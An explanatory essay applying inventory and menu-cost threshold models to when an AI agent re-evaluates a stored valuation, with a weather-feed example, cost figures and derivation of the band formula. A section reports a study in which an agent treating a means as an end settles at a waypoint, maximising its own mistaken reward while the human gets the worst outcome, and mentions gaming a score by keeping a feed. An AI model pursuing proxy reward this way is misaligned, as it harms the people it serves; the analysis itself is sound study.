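# Threshold rules for re-evaluation: what menu-cost and sunk-cost models say about when an agent revisits a stored valuation

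## Threshold rules and stored valuations

Under a threshold rule, an agent leaves an earlier decision alone until it is wrong by more than a certain amount, then corrects it all at once. Such rules make sense when each correction has a fixed cost, regardless of its size. Economists developed the theory for inventories and shop prices and later applied it to investment. In principle, it also applies to an AI agent that once calculated how much a resource was worth to it and has relied on that valuation since.

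Suppose an agent forecasts electricity demand for a utility and pays for a feed of weather-station readings. The feed is valuable only because it improves the forecasts. In January the agent reran the previous year's forecasts with and without the feed, put a price on the difference in error, considered the alternatives, and valued the feed at $1,000 a month. Every week or so since then, it has had to decide whether to renew the feed, pay extra for faster updates, or drop another source to stay within budget. Each time, it uses the stored $1,000 figure without rerunning the comparison.

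That $1,000 is a stored (or cached) valuation, which is the value an agent assigned to a means during earlier planning and still uses without recalculating it. The fresh value is what the agent would assign to the feed if it planned again now from its ends. In January the two were equal.

An agent with unlimited computation would have no reason to store valuations. It could derive the worth of the feed from the worth of good forecasts every time the question arose. A real agent has limited computation, and a full comparison would often use more of it than a small decision justifies. Organisations face the same difficulty. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, describe the head of a sub-agency who should be serving the whole organisation but cannot calculate how an action affects it, because the other sub-agencies' actions are unknown. They suggest that the centre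 can hand down a list of "intrinsic prices". If each sub-agency maximises its net revenue at those prices, the organisation as a whole does as well as it can. A stored valuation plays the same role inside a single agent, which sets it when planning and uses it in everyday decisions. Arrow and colleagues add the condition that the prices are correct for given resources and technology.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) go a step further and argue that an agent unable to plan very far ahead can sensibly learn to value earlier learners' goals for their own sake. They accept that these goals may diverge somewhat from the rewards that first justified them. This error is much like an outdated valuation of the feed, except that the agent no longer treats the goal as a means.

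The stored valuation goes out of date when the feed's contribution to accurate forecasts changes, even if the feed itself stays the same. A public weather service may start to publish similar readings for free, or the agent's own forecasting model may improve until it needs fewer inputs. The utility may switch from requesting daily forecasts to seasonal ones, to which hourly station readings add little. Conversely, if a rival source shuts down, the feed becomes worth more than $1,000. In all these cases the agent wants accurate forecasts as much as before, but its stored valuation of the feed is wrong.

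Anyone who depends on such an agent, or pays its bills, will want to know when it would re-evaluate the feed and how wrong the valuation can be by then.

### The gap, the band and the trigger

The gap (x) is the stored valuation minus the fresh value. If the stored valuation is $1,000 and the fresh value has fallen to $870, the agent overvalues the feed by $130 and the gap is positive. The gap is negative if the fresh value has risen above $1,000. The worked examples measure the gap in log points, which are nearly the same as per cent for small gaps, because proportions are easier to compare across different means than dollar amounts. The gap in the $870 example is 14 log points.

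A gap does harm by distorting the agent's decisions. An agent that slightly overvalues the feed will make almost all the same choices as a well-informed one, and its few mistakes will be between options of nearly equal value. If it overvalues the feed by half, it will pay for upgrades it should refuse and give up better sources to keep the feed. The running loss therefore starts out tiny and climbs faster as the gap widens. The loss curvature (B) measures how fast it climbs.

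The agent must weigh that loss against the cost of re-evaluation, which means working out a fresh value and replacing the stored one. For the forecasting agent this is a long computing job that delays other work, and it takes the same effort whether it confirms the stored $1,000 or finds that the value is now $400. Economists call the fixed cost of making a change, whatever its size, a menu cost (ψ), after the restaurant that must reprint its menu to alter one price. They distinguish it from the observation cost (φ), the fixed cost of finding out how large the gap is.

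Re-evaluating has a fixed cost, and the loss from a gap grows slowly at first, so small gaps are not worth correcting. The inaction band, from -x̄ to x̄, is the range of gaps within which it is optimal to leave the stored valuation alone. The trigger is the event that starts a re-evaluation, which in a threshold rule is the gap reaching the edge of the band. The reset point is the gap after the re-evaluation, which is zero for an agent that overwrites the old number with the fresh value.

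Suppose, for illustration, that the edge lies at 20 log points. If the stored value is $1,000, the agent does nothing while the fresh value stays between about $819 and $1,221. Say the fresh value falls to $940 in February and $870 in March, rises to $905 in April, and falls to $810 in May. The gap is about 6, 14 and 10 log points in the first three months, so the agent keeps the stored $1,000. In May the gap passes 20, and the agent re-evaluates and stores $810. The band now runs from about $663 to $989, so if the fresh value climbed back to $1,000, the agent would re-evaluate again on the way up.

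The volatility and drift of the fresh value determine how soon the gap reaches the edge. Volatility (σ) is the size of the value's random movements, such as the swings in that example. Drift (μ) is its steady trend. For example, if free public data improve a little every month, the paid feed loses value at a fairly predictable pace.

A threshold rule tells the agent to act when the gap reaches a certain size, but the gap depends on the fresh value, which the agent has not yet worked out. The classic price models assume that the firm does not face this problem. Danziger (1981), in *On the Optimal Policy of Price Adjustments*, explicitly assumes that the firm knows the profit it could obtain at alternative prices. The forecasting agent is in nearly the same position if only the full comparison takes much effort and it has an easy running indicator of the gap, such as a tally of its errors on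 days when it happens to forecast without the feed. Without such an indicator, it must spend effort just to learn the size of the gap, and the best rule takes a different form.

### From stock rooms to prices and investment

According to *Economic Theory and the World of Practice* (Caplin and Leahy 2010), the theory began with the practical problem of how to balance the costs of ordering goods and of running out against the cost of holding too much stock. Arrow and his co-authors took up the problem in the summer of 1950 at a logistics conference of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. They assumed that handling an order costs the same whatever its size. Ordering continuously would therefore be infinitely expensive, so nobody should do it.

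Their rule for uncertain demand uses two numbers. The firm orders nothing while its stock is above the lower number, s. When the stock falls to s or below, the firm orders enough to bring it up to the higher number, S. Economists have since called rules of this kind Ss rules. Under an Ss rule, an agent does nothing until a quantity reaches a limit, then resets it to a chosen level.

The 1951 paper assumed the form of the rule and looked for the best values of s and S. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf proved that no other kind of rule could do better under certain conditions. As Iglehart (1963) summarises the result, a pair of critical numbers describes the best policy when an order costs a fixed amount plus a constant price per unit and the other costs are convex, meaning that each further step away from the cheapest level adds at least as much cost as the step before. Scarf's proof covered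 a limited number of periods, and Iglehart extended it to an unlimited horizon. The convexity condition carries over to stored valuations, so the case for a simple band is strongest where the loss rises steadily with the gap.

Economists next applied threshold rules to prices, which are close to stored valuations because someone set them earlier and conditions have since changed. In Robert Barro's 1972 model, a firm pays a fixed cost for every price change while demand follows a random walk, moving up or down in unpredictable steps. Barro assumed that the firm changes its price when demand has moved by a ceiling or a floor amount. His model corresponds to a data feed with volatility but no drift. In 1977, Eytan Sheshinski and Yoram Weiss studied the opposite case, drift without volatility, in which the general price level rises at a constant rate and there is no uncertainty. *Inflation, Costs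 of Adjustment, and the Amplitude of Real Price Changes* (Sheshinski, Tishler and Weiss, 1981) restates their finding that the firm changes its price periodically and follows an Ss rule in its real price, meaning its price relative to the general level.

A stock only runs down between orders, so one limit is enough, but a price can turn out too high or too low and needs a limit on each side. Danziger proved that, for a firm with random shocks to both demand and costs and a small adjustment cost, the best rule has a ceiling and a floor at equal distances from a reset point at the profit-maximising price. The rule is symmetric because a price that is too high costs the firm as much as one that is too low, shocks in both directions are equally likely, and a price change costs the same in either direction. If any of these conditions fails, the band may become asymmetric. A firm facing steady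 inflation, for example, resets its price above the current best level because it knows inflation will push the real price below that level before the next change. An agent that expected the feed to keep losing worth could likewise store a number somewhat below the fresh value. Storing the fresh value itself would give up the benefit of allowing for that decline.

The third field was investment, where the fixed cost is that of entering or leaving a line of business. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, found that a firm has two trigger prices, a high one for entering and a low one for leaving. A firm that enters at the high price stays in when the price falls back between the two. This is hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has been reversed. The forecasting agent is exposed to it if connecting the feed took substantial set-up work that it could not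 recover by cancelling.

### Thresholds, schedules and random dates

All these rules are state-dependent, meaning that the agent acts when the gap is large enough. The main alternative is a time-dependent rule, under which the agent acts on a schedule or at random dates. In *Are State- and Time-Dependent Models Really Different?*, Alvarez, Lippi and Passadore (2017) distinguish the two by whether the times between changes are statistically independent of the state, which for the agent is the gap. They trace state-dependent rules to a fixed cost of changing the price and time-dependent rules to a fixed cost of observing the state.

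Under the simplest time-dependent rule, the agent re-evaluates the feed on a fixed schedule, such as the first day of each quarter, whatever has happened in between. In Guillermo Calvo's 1983 model, which macroeconomists use widely because it is easy to handle, the firm has the same chance of being able to reset its price in every period, however long ago it last did so. If the chance is one in four each month, the average wait for the next re-evaluation is four months, even for a valuation that has already gone a year without one. About three valuations in a hundred would last that long. The model is an odd description of deliberate choice, but it may describe an agent fairly well if its re-evaluations are side effects of unrelated events, such as an operator clearing its memory.

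The three rules differ in their hazard, the chance that the agent re-evaluates in the next moment. Under a threshold rule with a visible gap, the hazard is zero inside the band, and re-evaluation is certain at the edge. The hazard depends only on the date under a calendar rule and is constant under Calvo's lottery.

Without uncertainty, the first two cannot be told apart. If the feed loses value at a constant, known rate, the gap takes the same number of weeks to reach the edge every time, so a threshold rule triggers re-evaluation at regular intervals. Sheshinski and Weiss found this for prices, which stay fixed for equal intervals, and Arrow and colleagues found it for inventories when demand is constant. Mixtures are also common. The 1951 rule for uncertain demand lets the manager order only at regular times, and only if stock has crossed the threshold. One of their examples is an island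 depot that can order only when the mail boat calls. Similarly, if an agent checks its error tally once a month, the gap can pass the edge between checks.

The choice between threshold and time-dependent rules matters more when shocks are large. Alvarez and colleagues show that after a small shock common to all firms, both kinds of rule produce the same total response in output, provided the models match in how often firms change prices and in the kurtosis of those changes, a measure of how common very small and very large changes are relative to middling ones. The result holds for many firms taken together, when inflation is low and each firm's own shocks arrive smoothly. It suggests that the average behaviour of a large fleet of agents in quiet times would reveal little about the rule they follow. Beyond a certain size, however, a common shock pushes every firm with a threshold rule past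 its threshold, so all of them adjust at once, while firms on time-dependent rules still wait for their next adjustment date.

Suppose a free service appears overnight that supplies nearly everything the paid feed did, and the feed's fresh value drops from $1,000 to $200. An agent with a threshold rule re-evaluates as soon as it sees the gap between the stored and fresh values. An agent that re-evaluates quarterly may keep paying for almost three months, and one that re-evaluates at random times, as in Calvo's model, could keep paying for a year.

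The choice of rule therefore affects both how precisely we can predict the next re-evaluation and whether the error by then is limited. A calendar rule sets the exact date and Calvo's lottery sets only the average wait, but neither limits the error. A threshold rule leaves the date uncertain but limits the error to the width of the band, as long as the fresh value moves smoothly and the agent can see the gap. Jumps in the fresh value can push the error past the band. In Danziger's model the shocks are discrete, so the firm is usually already past the threshold when it acts, and its typical price change is larger than the threshold.

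## What an outdated valuation costs and what re-evaluating costs

The width of the inaction band depends on the cost of an error, the cost of correcting it and how fast the up-to-date value changes. Each quantity in the pricing models has a counterpart in an agent. Predicting a particular agent's behaviour requires figures for these three quantities.

| Quantity in the pricing model | Counterpart in an AI agent | How to measure it | Who bears the cost |
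|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Stored valuation of a means ($1,000 a month for the weather feed) | Read it from the agent's notes, or find the highest price the agent will pay | Nobody; it costs something only through the gap |
| Target price (the most profitable price now) | Fresh value | Rerun past tasks with and without the means, and price the difference | Whoever pays for the reruns |
| Loss curvature (B) | How fast decisions get worse as the gap widens | Give the agent wrong valuations of several sizes and record the losses | Mostly the user |
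| Volatility (σ) and drift (μ) | Random movement and steady trend in the fresh value | Work out the fresh value at regular dates; take the spread and average of its log changes | Nobody directly |
| Menu cost (ψ) | Replacing the valuation and revising plans built on it | Add up computing bills, delay and the hours other people spend adapting | The operator, and everyone who relies on the plan |
| Observation cost (φ) | Finding out how large the gap is | Add up the bills for a check that ends in no change | The operator, and users whose work has to wait |

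The fresh value is hard to measure because the feed's contribution depends on what else the agent reads. *FutureEval* (2026), Metaculus' review of the bots in its forecasting tournaments, reports that no search provider gave a consistent advantage across seasons. Winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, and the rest used 1.0. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a source may be worth more to an agent with few others. An evaluator should therefore remove the feed and leave the agent's other sources in place.

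An evaluator can estimate drift and volatility from a series of fresh values. In the earlier example, the feed was worth $1,000, $940, $870, $905 and $810 in successive months. The estimated drift is the average log change, about -5 log points a month, and the estimated volatility is the standard deviation of those changes, about 6.5 log points. Four changes are too few to separate a real trend from bad luck. The evaluator should collect the values on a fixed schedule, because re-evaluating only after large movements would leave the smaller ones out of the record.

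An agent's computation can easily be counted twice, in both φ and ψ. A shop that knows the right price still has to print the label, whereas an agent can overwrite a number with almost no effort and does most of its work in finding the new one. If the agent can already detect the gap from an error tally that takes little computation, the full comparison is part of the cost of making a change and belongs in ψ. If it can detect the gap only through the full comparison, it has to run that comparison even when the stored number turns out to be fine, so the comparison belongs in φ. In that case, ψ contains little except the disruption to others.

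### What firms pay to change a price

*The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues, 1997) measured the cost of changing prices at five large US supermarket chains. The data came from a company that sold electronic shelf labels and so had a reason to exaggerate, but the chains' managers found the figures similar to their own. At four of the chains, the average store changed 3,916 prices a week at a cost of $105,887 a year. That was 0.70 per cent of revenue and about 35 per cent of net margin, but only $0.52 per price change. Labour made up 70 per cent of the cost, and mistakes, such as wrong labels and the refunds they led to, made up another 19 per cent.

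The fifth chain operated in a state where the law required a price tag on every item as well as on the shelf. Each price change cost it $1.33, and it changed about 6 per cent of its prices a week, compared with about 16 per cent at the other chains. Other differences between the states might explain some of this gap, but the fifth chain also changed prices more than three times as often on the 400 products exempt from the law as on the rest.

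These figures exclude the cost of deciding on the new prices. Levy and colleagues estimated it separately at up to $2.9 million a year for a whole chain, or about $7,250 for each of some 400 stores. If each store had employed a pricing team a quarter the size of the one at headquarters, the cost would have been $725,000 per store. A fleet of agents can similarly save money by sharing one re-evaluation, if the means is worth about the same to all of them.

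Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues (2004) found in *Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment* that one manufacturer spent far more on deciding and defending its prices than on printing them. The firm sold about 8,000 machinery-maintenance products to other businesses. The researchers interviewed staff, sat in on pricing meetings and valued the time at $50 an hour. In 1997 the firm spent $1,216,445 on changing prices, or 1.22 per cent of revenue and 20 per cent of net margin.

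| Type of cost | Amount in 1997 | Share of total | Nearest counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: printing and sending out price lists | $43,380 | 3.6% | Overwriting the stored number |
| Managerial: gathering information, deciding, explaining the decision to sales staff | $280,150 | 23.0% | Computation and data for the fresh value |
| Customer: presenting the new prices and negotiating | $892,915 | 73.4% | Disruption to those who rely on the agent's plan |

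Managerial costs were more than six times the physical menu cost, and customer costs more than twenty times. The 25 largest customers, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, accounted for 44 per cent of the customer costs, because the firm flew managers out to meet them. Most small customers needed no more than a phone call. For an agent, too, disruption probably depends more on how much people have built on its plan than on how many people use it. The figures leave out what customers spent on adapting, so they understate the total cost.

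The firm could have changed its regular prices at no extra printing cost in the supplementary price list it sent out every month, but it never did. Managers did not want to reopen negotiations, so when a foreign currency weakened, they did not consider acting until the dollar had risen by more than 11 per cent. If an agent's costs break down similarly, cheaper computation alone will not make it re-evaluate much more often.

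Printing costs were the same for large and small changes, but managerial and customer costs rose with the size of the change, which conflicts with the standard model. Seven people spent three days debating strategy before a year of large changes, whereas three people settled it the following year, when the changes were smaller. Managers sometimes proposed a smaller change than they wanted, to avoid a dispute. An agent whose users resist large revisions might likewise correct only part of the gap. This evidence comes from a single firm and is more informative about organisations than about software.

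### What a re-evaluation costs an agent

Language-model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) describes how to calculate a planning agent's cost by counting the input and output tokens of every call, including calls that correct earlier ones, and applying the price of each. *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) uses prices of $2.50 per million input tokens, $10.00 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million cached input tokens, which the provider processed in an earlier call.

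At those rates, a small replanning step is very cheap. In *VLCP* (2026), a robot-control system, a model looks at the scene every 50 steps and rewrites the robot's control code. The median replan used 43,000 input tokens, about 84 per cent of them eligible for caching, and 349 output tokens. This would cost roughly 3 cents with caching, or 11 cents without. It also took 18.8 seconds, and in robot control that delay may matter more than the money.

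A re-evaluation that has to gather evidence costs much more. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast prediction-market questions and then return to the same questions at later dates. Across five commercial models, a forecast researched from scratch cost between $2.74 and $5.85 on average. Carrying a notebook of earlier findings from one date to the next cut this to between $2.02 and $3.90, but it improved accuracy for only half of the 12 models tested. A forecast with no research cost $0.18 to $0.28, so most of the money went on searching and reading.

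The price of a forecast depends heavily on how much research the designer allows. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) limited its agent to ten steps and ran 2,000 forecasts for well under $1,000, or less than 50 cents each. The most heavily researched forecasts in *Forecast-Dojo* averaged 137 calls to search, reading and coding tools.

If the forecasting agent makes one forecast a day, its January comparison took 730 runs, half of them without the feed. Those runs would cost about $2,000 to $4,300 at the *Forecast-Dojo* prices for researched forecasts, which is two to four months of the feed's entire stored value. They would cost about $130 to $200 if the data were already on file and no run needed new research. The agent could also test a sample of 50 days, which would cost $274 to $585 with research but give a less accurate new value.

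For the same spending, re-evaluating improves accuracy much more when circumstances have changed. Ye and colleagues sorted the intervals between forecasts by how much new evidence had appeared, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, a squared-error measure where lower is better. For agents that started from scratch each time, the score improved by 0.071 in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

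The effort of replanning isn't strictly fixed either. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how replanning becomes slower and less predictable as an agent's record of past events grows and more agents add messages. An agent that postpones a re-evaluation may therefore need more time for it later. Replanning can also use more tokens than the work it is meant to improve. In a small exploratory test of three models on competition mathematics, *TRIAGE* (2026) found that replanning used 1.1 to 4.7 times as many tokens as solving the problems. The ratio somewhat overstates the difference because it counts the input tokens for replanning but only the output tokens for solving.

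The computing bill doesn't include the cost of adjusting the people and systems downstream. Suppose the agent decides that the feed is worth much less than $1,000 and cancels it. The utility's maintenance planner, who used the same readings, must find another source, and the utility's engineers must check the new forecasts before using them to schedule power stations. Ten hours of their time at $50 an hour would cost $500, about as much as the 50-day test.

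Reusing old plans saves money but reduces quality somewhat. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) reports that adapting stored plans to similar new tasks cut costs by 50 per cent and delays by 27 per cent, on average, while keeping 96.6 per cent of the best achievable accuracy. The 3.4 per cent loss is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how the loss grows as the gap between the stored and current valuations widens, which an agent needs to know to decide when to re-evaluate.

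### Why the loss is usually assumed to be quadratic

The standard assumption is that the running loss equals B times the gap squared. The loss is lowest when the gap is zero, because the agent is then making the best choices it can. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point and approximately a parabola nearby. The assumption is common because this reasoning doesn't depend on the details of the agent.

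A simple purchasing problem gives the same result. Suppose the feed's supplier quotes a new price each month, equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $1,500, and the agent buys if the price is below its stored value of $1,000. If the fresh value is $900, the agent overpays only when the price falls between $900 and $1,000. The chance of that is one in ten and the average overpayment is $50, so the expected loss is $5 a month. If the fresh value is $800, the chance is one in five and the average overpayment is $100, so the expected loss is $20 a month. Doubling the gap quadruples the loss because overpayments become twice as likely and twice as large. If gaps are measured in log points (with 10 log points written as 0.10), B is about $500 a month for small gaps.

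The loss follows a parabola only because prices vary. If the supplier always charged $950, the outdated valuation would do no harm until the fresh value fell below $950, and then the loss would rise dollar for dollar. Even when prices vary, the quadratic formula overstates the loss from very large gaps. Once the fresh value is below $500, every purchase is a mistake, and each further dollar it falls adds 50 cents to the expected loss.

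The assumption fails much more seriously when a small error changes the agent's whole course of action. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can try to reach a waypoint, which gives a reward of −1 per step, and from the waypoint it can move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent rarely reaches the goal. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

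With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 - 1 = 99. The average is 0.97 per step, which is the best possible.

Suppose the agent's reward function is correct except at the waypoint, where it gives M/20, or 5, because the waypoint is useful for reaching the goal. Under this function, an agent that keeps completing circuits earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03, per step, while one that stops at the waypoint earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays at the waypoint permanently, and the human receives -1 per step, the worst average any behaviour could produce.

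The loss from this error jumps at a threshold instead of rising like a parabola. Stopping at the waypoint scores higher than completing circuits once the mistaken reward there exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. If the agent's reward function assigns the waypoint 0.98 instead of the correct -1, its behaviour is still perfect and the human loses nothing. At 1.00, the human's average falls from 0.97 to -1. An evaluator who tested only small errors would find no loss and conclude that the valuation hardly mattered.

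Marklund and colleagues define the confusion of means with ends as a reward function that mixes true reward with value, where value includes the rewards a state is expected to lead to later. With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 2 per cent value is enough to trap the agent. They prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, traps the agent if M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because the agent can seldom revisit the rewarding state and can stay as long as it likes in a useful state that gives poor reward.

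Such mixing can arise when a system learns rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream for their health looks much like someone who enjoys vegetables. The paper proves that when a common learning method compares single steps chosen by people who look ahead, it learns the value of each state instead of its reward. It also cites an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to a key. The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and it is an open question how often real environments share that structure.

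The forecasting agent avoids this trap as long as it uses the $1,000 only to decide what to pay for the feed. It would be at risk if it were also scored on keeping the feed, with a $1,000 credit for each month, because it could then raise its score without producing good forecasts. To check whether the loss is quadratic, an evaluator can test the agent at gaps of 10, 20 and 40 log points. Losses in a ratio of roughly 1 to 4 to 16 support that assumption over the range tested, and a sudden jump rules it out.

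### Agents that cannot re-optimise, and losses that fall on others

The pricing models assume a decision-maker that can stop and choose again, but a trained neural network may have no step at which it does so. Training adjusts the network's weights until its behaviour scores well. Any value it places on a means to an end is then implicit in those weights, with no separate number to compare with a new estimate or overwrite.

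In the robot experiments in *VLCP*, a system that wrote its control code once and never revised it completed 3.5 per cent of 57 tasks; with regular replanning, it completed 35.1 per cent. A fixed policy can still work very well until its circumstances change. The paper also examines VLA-0, a network trained on demonstrations, which succeeded 94 to 98 per cent of the time on familiar instructions. After a failure, it typically stalled or repeated the error, "with no way to rewrite the behavior that caused it". On one task, slightly rewording the instruction cut its success rate from 96 per cent to zero, although that figure rests on only ten attempts and some other tasks were unaffected.

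For such a network, re-evaluation means retraining. The developer pays for it and decides when it happens, so any inaction band is the developer's, not the network's. Many language-model agents combine the two arrangements, since they can recalculate a valuation written in their notes but not a preference built in by training.

The mapping also assumes that whoever decides when to re-evaluate bears the loss from an outdated valuation. A firm with an outdated price loses its own profit, but the agent in the three-state example loses nothing by its own measure. At the waypoint it earns almost five times what it would get by moving on, while the human's average falls to the minimum. Even if the agent could re-evaluate at no cost, its objective would give it no reason to leave.

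Milder cases are probably more common. If the utility scores its forecasting agent on accuracy alone and pays for data out of a separate budget, overpaying for the feed costs the utility money without lowering the agent's score. Conversely, an agent that ignores the hours other people spend adapting to its revisions will re-evaluate more often than they would like.

An evaluator therefore needs the costs and losses included in the agent's objective to predict what the agent will do, and the full costs and losses to everyone affected to judge what it should do. In the purchasing example, B is about $500 a month for the utility. If the agent's objective includes only a quarter of the overspending, the evaluator should use $125 a month to predict its behavior, and the agent will tolerate a wider gap than the utility would choose.

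## Calculating the band and the error inside it

An evaluator can calculate the width of the inaction band from the loss curvature, the volatility and the cost of re-evaluating, using one short formula. The formula applies to an agent that can see the gap at no cost, which is nearly true of the forecasting agent if it keeps an error tally.

In the model, a gap of x costs the agent Bx² per unit of time. The logarithm of the fresh value follows a random walk, and its change over any period has a mean of zero and a variance of σ² times the length of the period. Each re-evaluation costs ψ and returns the gap to zero. The agent's only choice is x̄, the size of gap at which it re-evaluates, and it sets x̄ to minimize its long-run cost per year.

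### Balancing two averages

Widening the band reduces the number of re-evaluations but allows larger errors. After each re-evaluation, the gap starts at zero and its expected square grows by σ² a year. At either edge of the band, its square is x̄². The gap therefore takes an average of x̄²/σ² years to reach an edge, so the agent re-evaluates σ²/x̄² times a year and spends ψσ²/x̄² a year on it.

The average loss from errors depends on how much time the gap spends at each size. The gap is most often near zero, because every re-evaluation returns it there, and rarely near the edges, because a gap that large soon reaches the edge and triggers a re-evaluation. Between zero and either edge, the share of time falls in a straight line. Upward and downward steps are equally likely, so only a straight line balances arrivals and departures at every gap size in between. The resulting triangular distribution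 has variance x̄²/6, so the average loss is Bx̄²/6 a year.

The agent's total cost per year is the sum of the two:

ψσ²/x̄² + Bx̄²/6

Widening the band lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where the two terms are equal, which gives

x̄ = (6σ²ψ/B)^(1/4)

*Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) introduced a way to approximate such bands with explicit formulas, where economists had previously needed numerical solutions. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) credits the fourth-root result to Dixit and reaches it by a different argument.

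The derivation from averages follows Cohen, Henckel and colleagues (2018), in *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests*. Their agent is unusually close to one with a stored valuation. It keeps an estimate of an unknown quantity, loses a little whenever that estimate differs from the best current one, and incurs a fixed cost to change it. They suggest the cost could arise because the estimate feeds into a more complex decision, which the agent must recalibrate after every change. The correct formula is in the paper's appendix. The main text has a 2 in place of the 6 because of a sign error in a second derivative, which would make the band 24 per cent too narrow.

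### Value matching and smooth pasting

Economists usually derive the band from two conditions at its edge. Let V(x) be the expected total future cost to an agent with a gap of x. The first condition, value matching, is that V(x̄) = V(0) + ψ. This means that at the edge, the expected cost of carrying on equals the cost of a re-evaluation, ψ, plus the expected cost of starting again from a gap of zero.

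Value matching holds for any edge the agent might adopt, so it cannot determine the edge by itself. If the agent always re-evaluates at a gap of 0.05, its expected cost there is V(0) + ψ, even if another edge would be better. The second condition, smooth pasting, picks out the best edge by requiring the slope of V to be zero there.

The edge is optimal only if the expected cost levels off as the gap reaches it. Beyond the edge, the expected cost is flat at V(0) + ψ, because the agent would pay ψ and reset from any point there. If the cost is still rising steeply as the gap reaches the edge, the edge is too close in. The agent should wait a little longer, because a small move back towards zero would save it a good deal, while a small move outwards would add almost nothing to its cost. If the cost is falling as the gap reaches the edge, it must have been above V(0) + ψ just before, so the agent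 should have reset earlier.

*Real Option AI* (2025) uses the same condition in a model of a company deciding when to patch an AI system it has released. At the trigger, a tiny free improvement in the system would be worth nothing to the company because it is about to pay for a full correction anyway.

Alvarez and colleagues turn the two conditions into a formula by approximating V with a polynomial in x² and x⁴. They need the fourth power because V curves upwards near zero and then levels off towards the edges. They report that the approximation is very accurate over a large range of ψ. When future costs count as much as present ones, the two conditions give the same x̄ as the averages.

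### A worked example

Alvarez and colleagues consider B = 20 and σ = 0.2 a year realistic for a firm setting a price. This B corresponds to a markup of about 15 per cent over cost. Their illustrations use ψ = 0.03, which means that changing the price costs the firm 3 per cent of its annual profit. For an agent, the unit of cost, instead of annual profit, could be the yearly benefit of the decisions that the valuation guides. The choice of unit does not affect the band, which depends on ψ and B only through their ratio.

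| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the band | (6σ²ψ/B)^(1/4) | ±0.138 |
| Re-evaluations | σ²/x̄² | 2.1 a year |
| Mean absolute gap | x̄/3 | 0.046 |
| Running loss at the edge | Bx̄² | 0.38 a year |
| Average running loss | Bx̄²/6 | 0.063 a year |
| Average spending on re-evaluation | ψσ²/x̄² | 0.063 a year |

With these values, an agent that had stored $1,000 would keep that figure while the fresh value stayed between about $871 and $1,148. The gap between the stored and fresh values is below 0.069, half the distance to the edge of the band, three quarters of the time, and above 0.124 only 1 per cent of the time. But the agent always re-evaluates at a gap of 0.138, three times the average, so anyone who judged its accuracy by the size of its revisions would think it much less accurate than it normally is.

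The date of the next re-evaluation is harder to predict than the size of the error. The average interval is 5.7 months, but one interval in ten is shorter than 45 days, half are shorter than 4.3 months, and about 9 per cent last more than a year. The hazard starts at zero because the gap takes time to reach the edge. It then climbs and levels off at about 2.6 a year, or roughly a one-in-five chance each month. After that, a valuation that has lasted ten months is no more likely to change in the next month than one that has lasted six.

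The forecast improves if the evaluator also knows the current gap, x. The expected time to the next re-evaluation is then (x̄² − x²)/σ². With a gap of 0.10, the expected time falls from 5.7 months to 2.7.

The weather feed gives a much wider band. In the purchasing example, B was about $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. The fresh values had a monthly volatility of about 6.5 log points, or 0.225 a year, because volatility grows with the square root of time. If the 50-day test costs $300 and the staff time for adapting to the result costs $500, ψ is $800. The formula gives edges of ±0.45, so the fresh value could fall to about $640 or rise to about $1,570 before the agent acted. The agent would wait about four years on average.

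The loss at the edge is only about $100 a month and a re-evaluation costs eight times as much, so this is less negligent than it sounds. The $100 estimate is rough for gaps this large. A direct calculation from the supplier's price range gives a loss of $65 a month at the lower edge and $158 at the upper one, so the best band would extend further down than up. A re-evaluation would have to cost only about $32 for the edge to lie at 20 log points, as in the first illustration of the band.

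### What the fourth root implies

Re-evaluations have to become very much cheaper before the band narrows noticeably. A cost 10,000 times smaller narrows it only tenfold.

| Cost of a re-evaluation (ψ) | Edge of the band | Re-evaluations a year | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | ±0.138 | 2.1 | 0.126 |
| 0.003 | ±0.077 | 6.7 | 0.040 |
| 0.0003 | ±0.044 | 21 | 0.013 |
| 0.000003 | ±0.014 | 211 | 0.0013 |

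The fourth root arises because the frequency of re-evaluation and the loss from errors both depend on the square of the band's width. Halving the band quadruples the number of re-evaluations, since a random walk covers half the distance in a quarter of the time. It also removes three quarters of the loss from errors, but that loss is already small if the band is narrow. Each further halving therefore requires more additional re-evaluations and removes less loss. As a result, falling computing prices improve accuracy less than proportionally, even if ψ consists entirely of computing costs.

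*Real Option AI* reaches a similar result for its company. A higher fixed cost of patching makes the company tolerate worse performance before it acts, and makes the eventual correction larger.

If volatility (σ) doubles, the band widens by 41 per cent and the agent re-evaluates twice as often. An agent in a turbulent market may therefore revise its valuations more often than one in a quiet market and still have larger errors.

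Because the formula takes a fourth root, errors in the inputs produce smaller errors in the band. If an agent overestimates ψ by a factor of two, its band is 19 per cent too wide and its total cost is only 6 per cent above the minimum. This helps because the disruption that a re-evaluation causes to other people is hard to measure.

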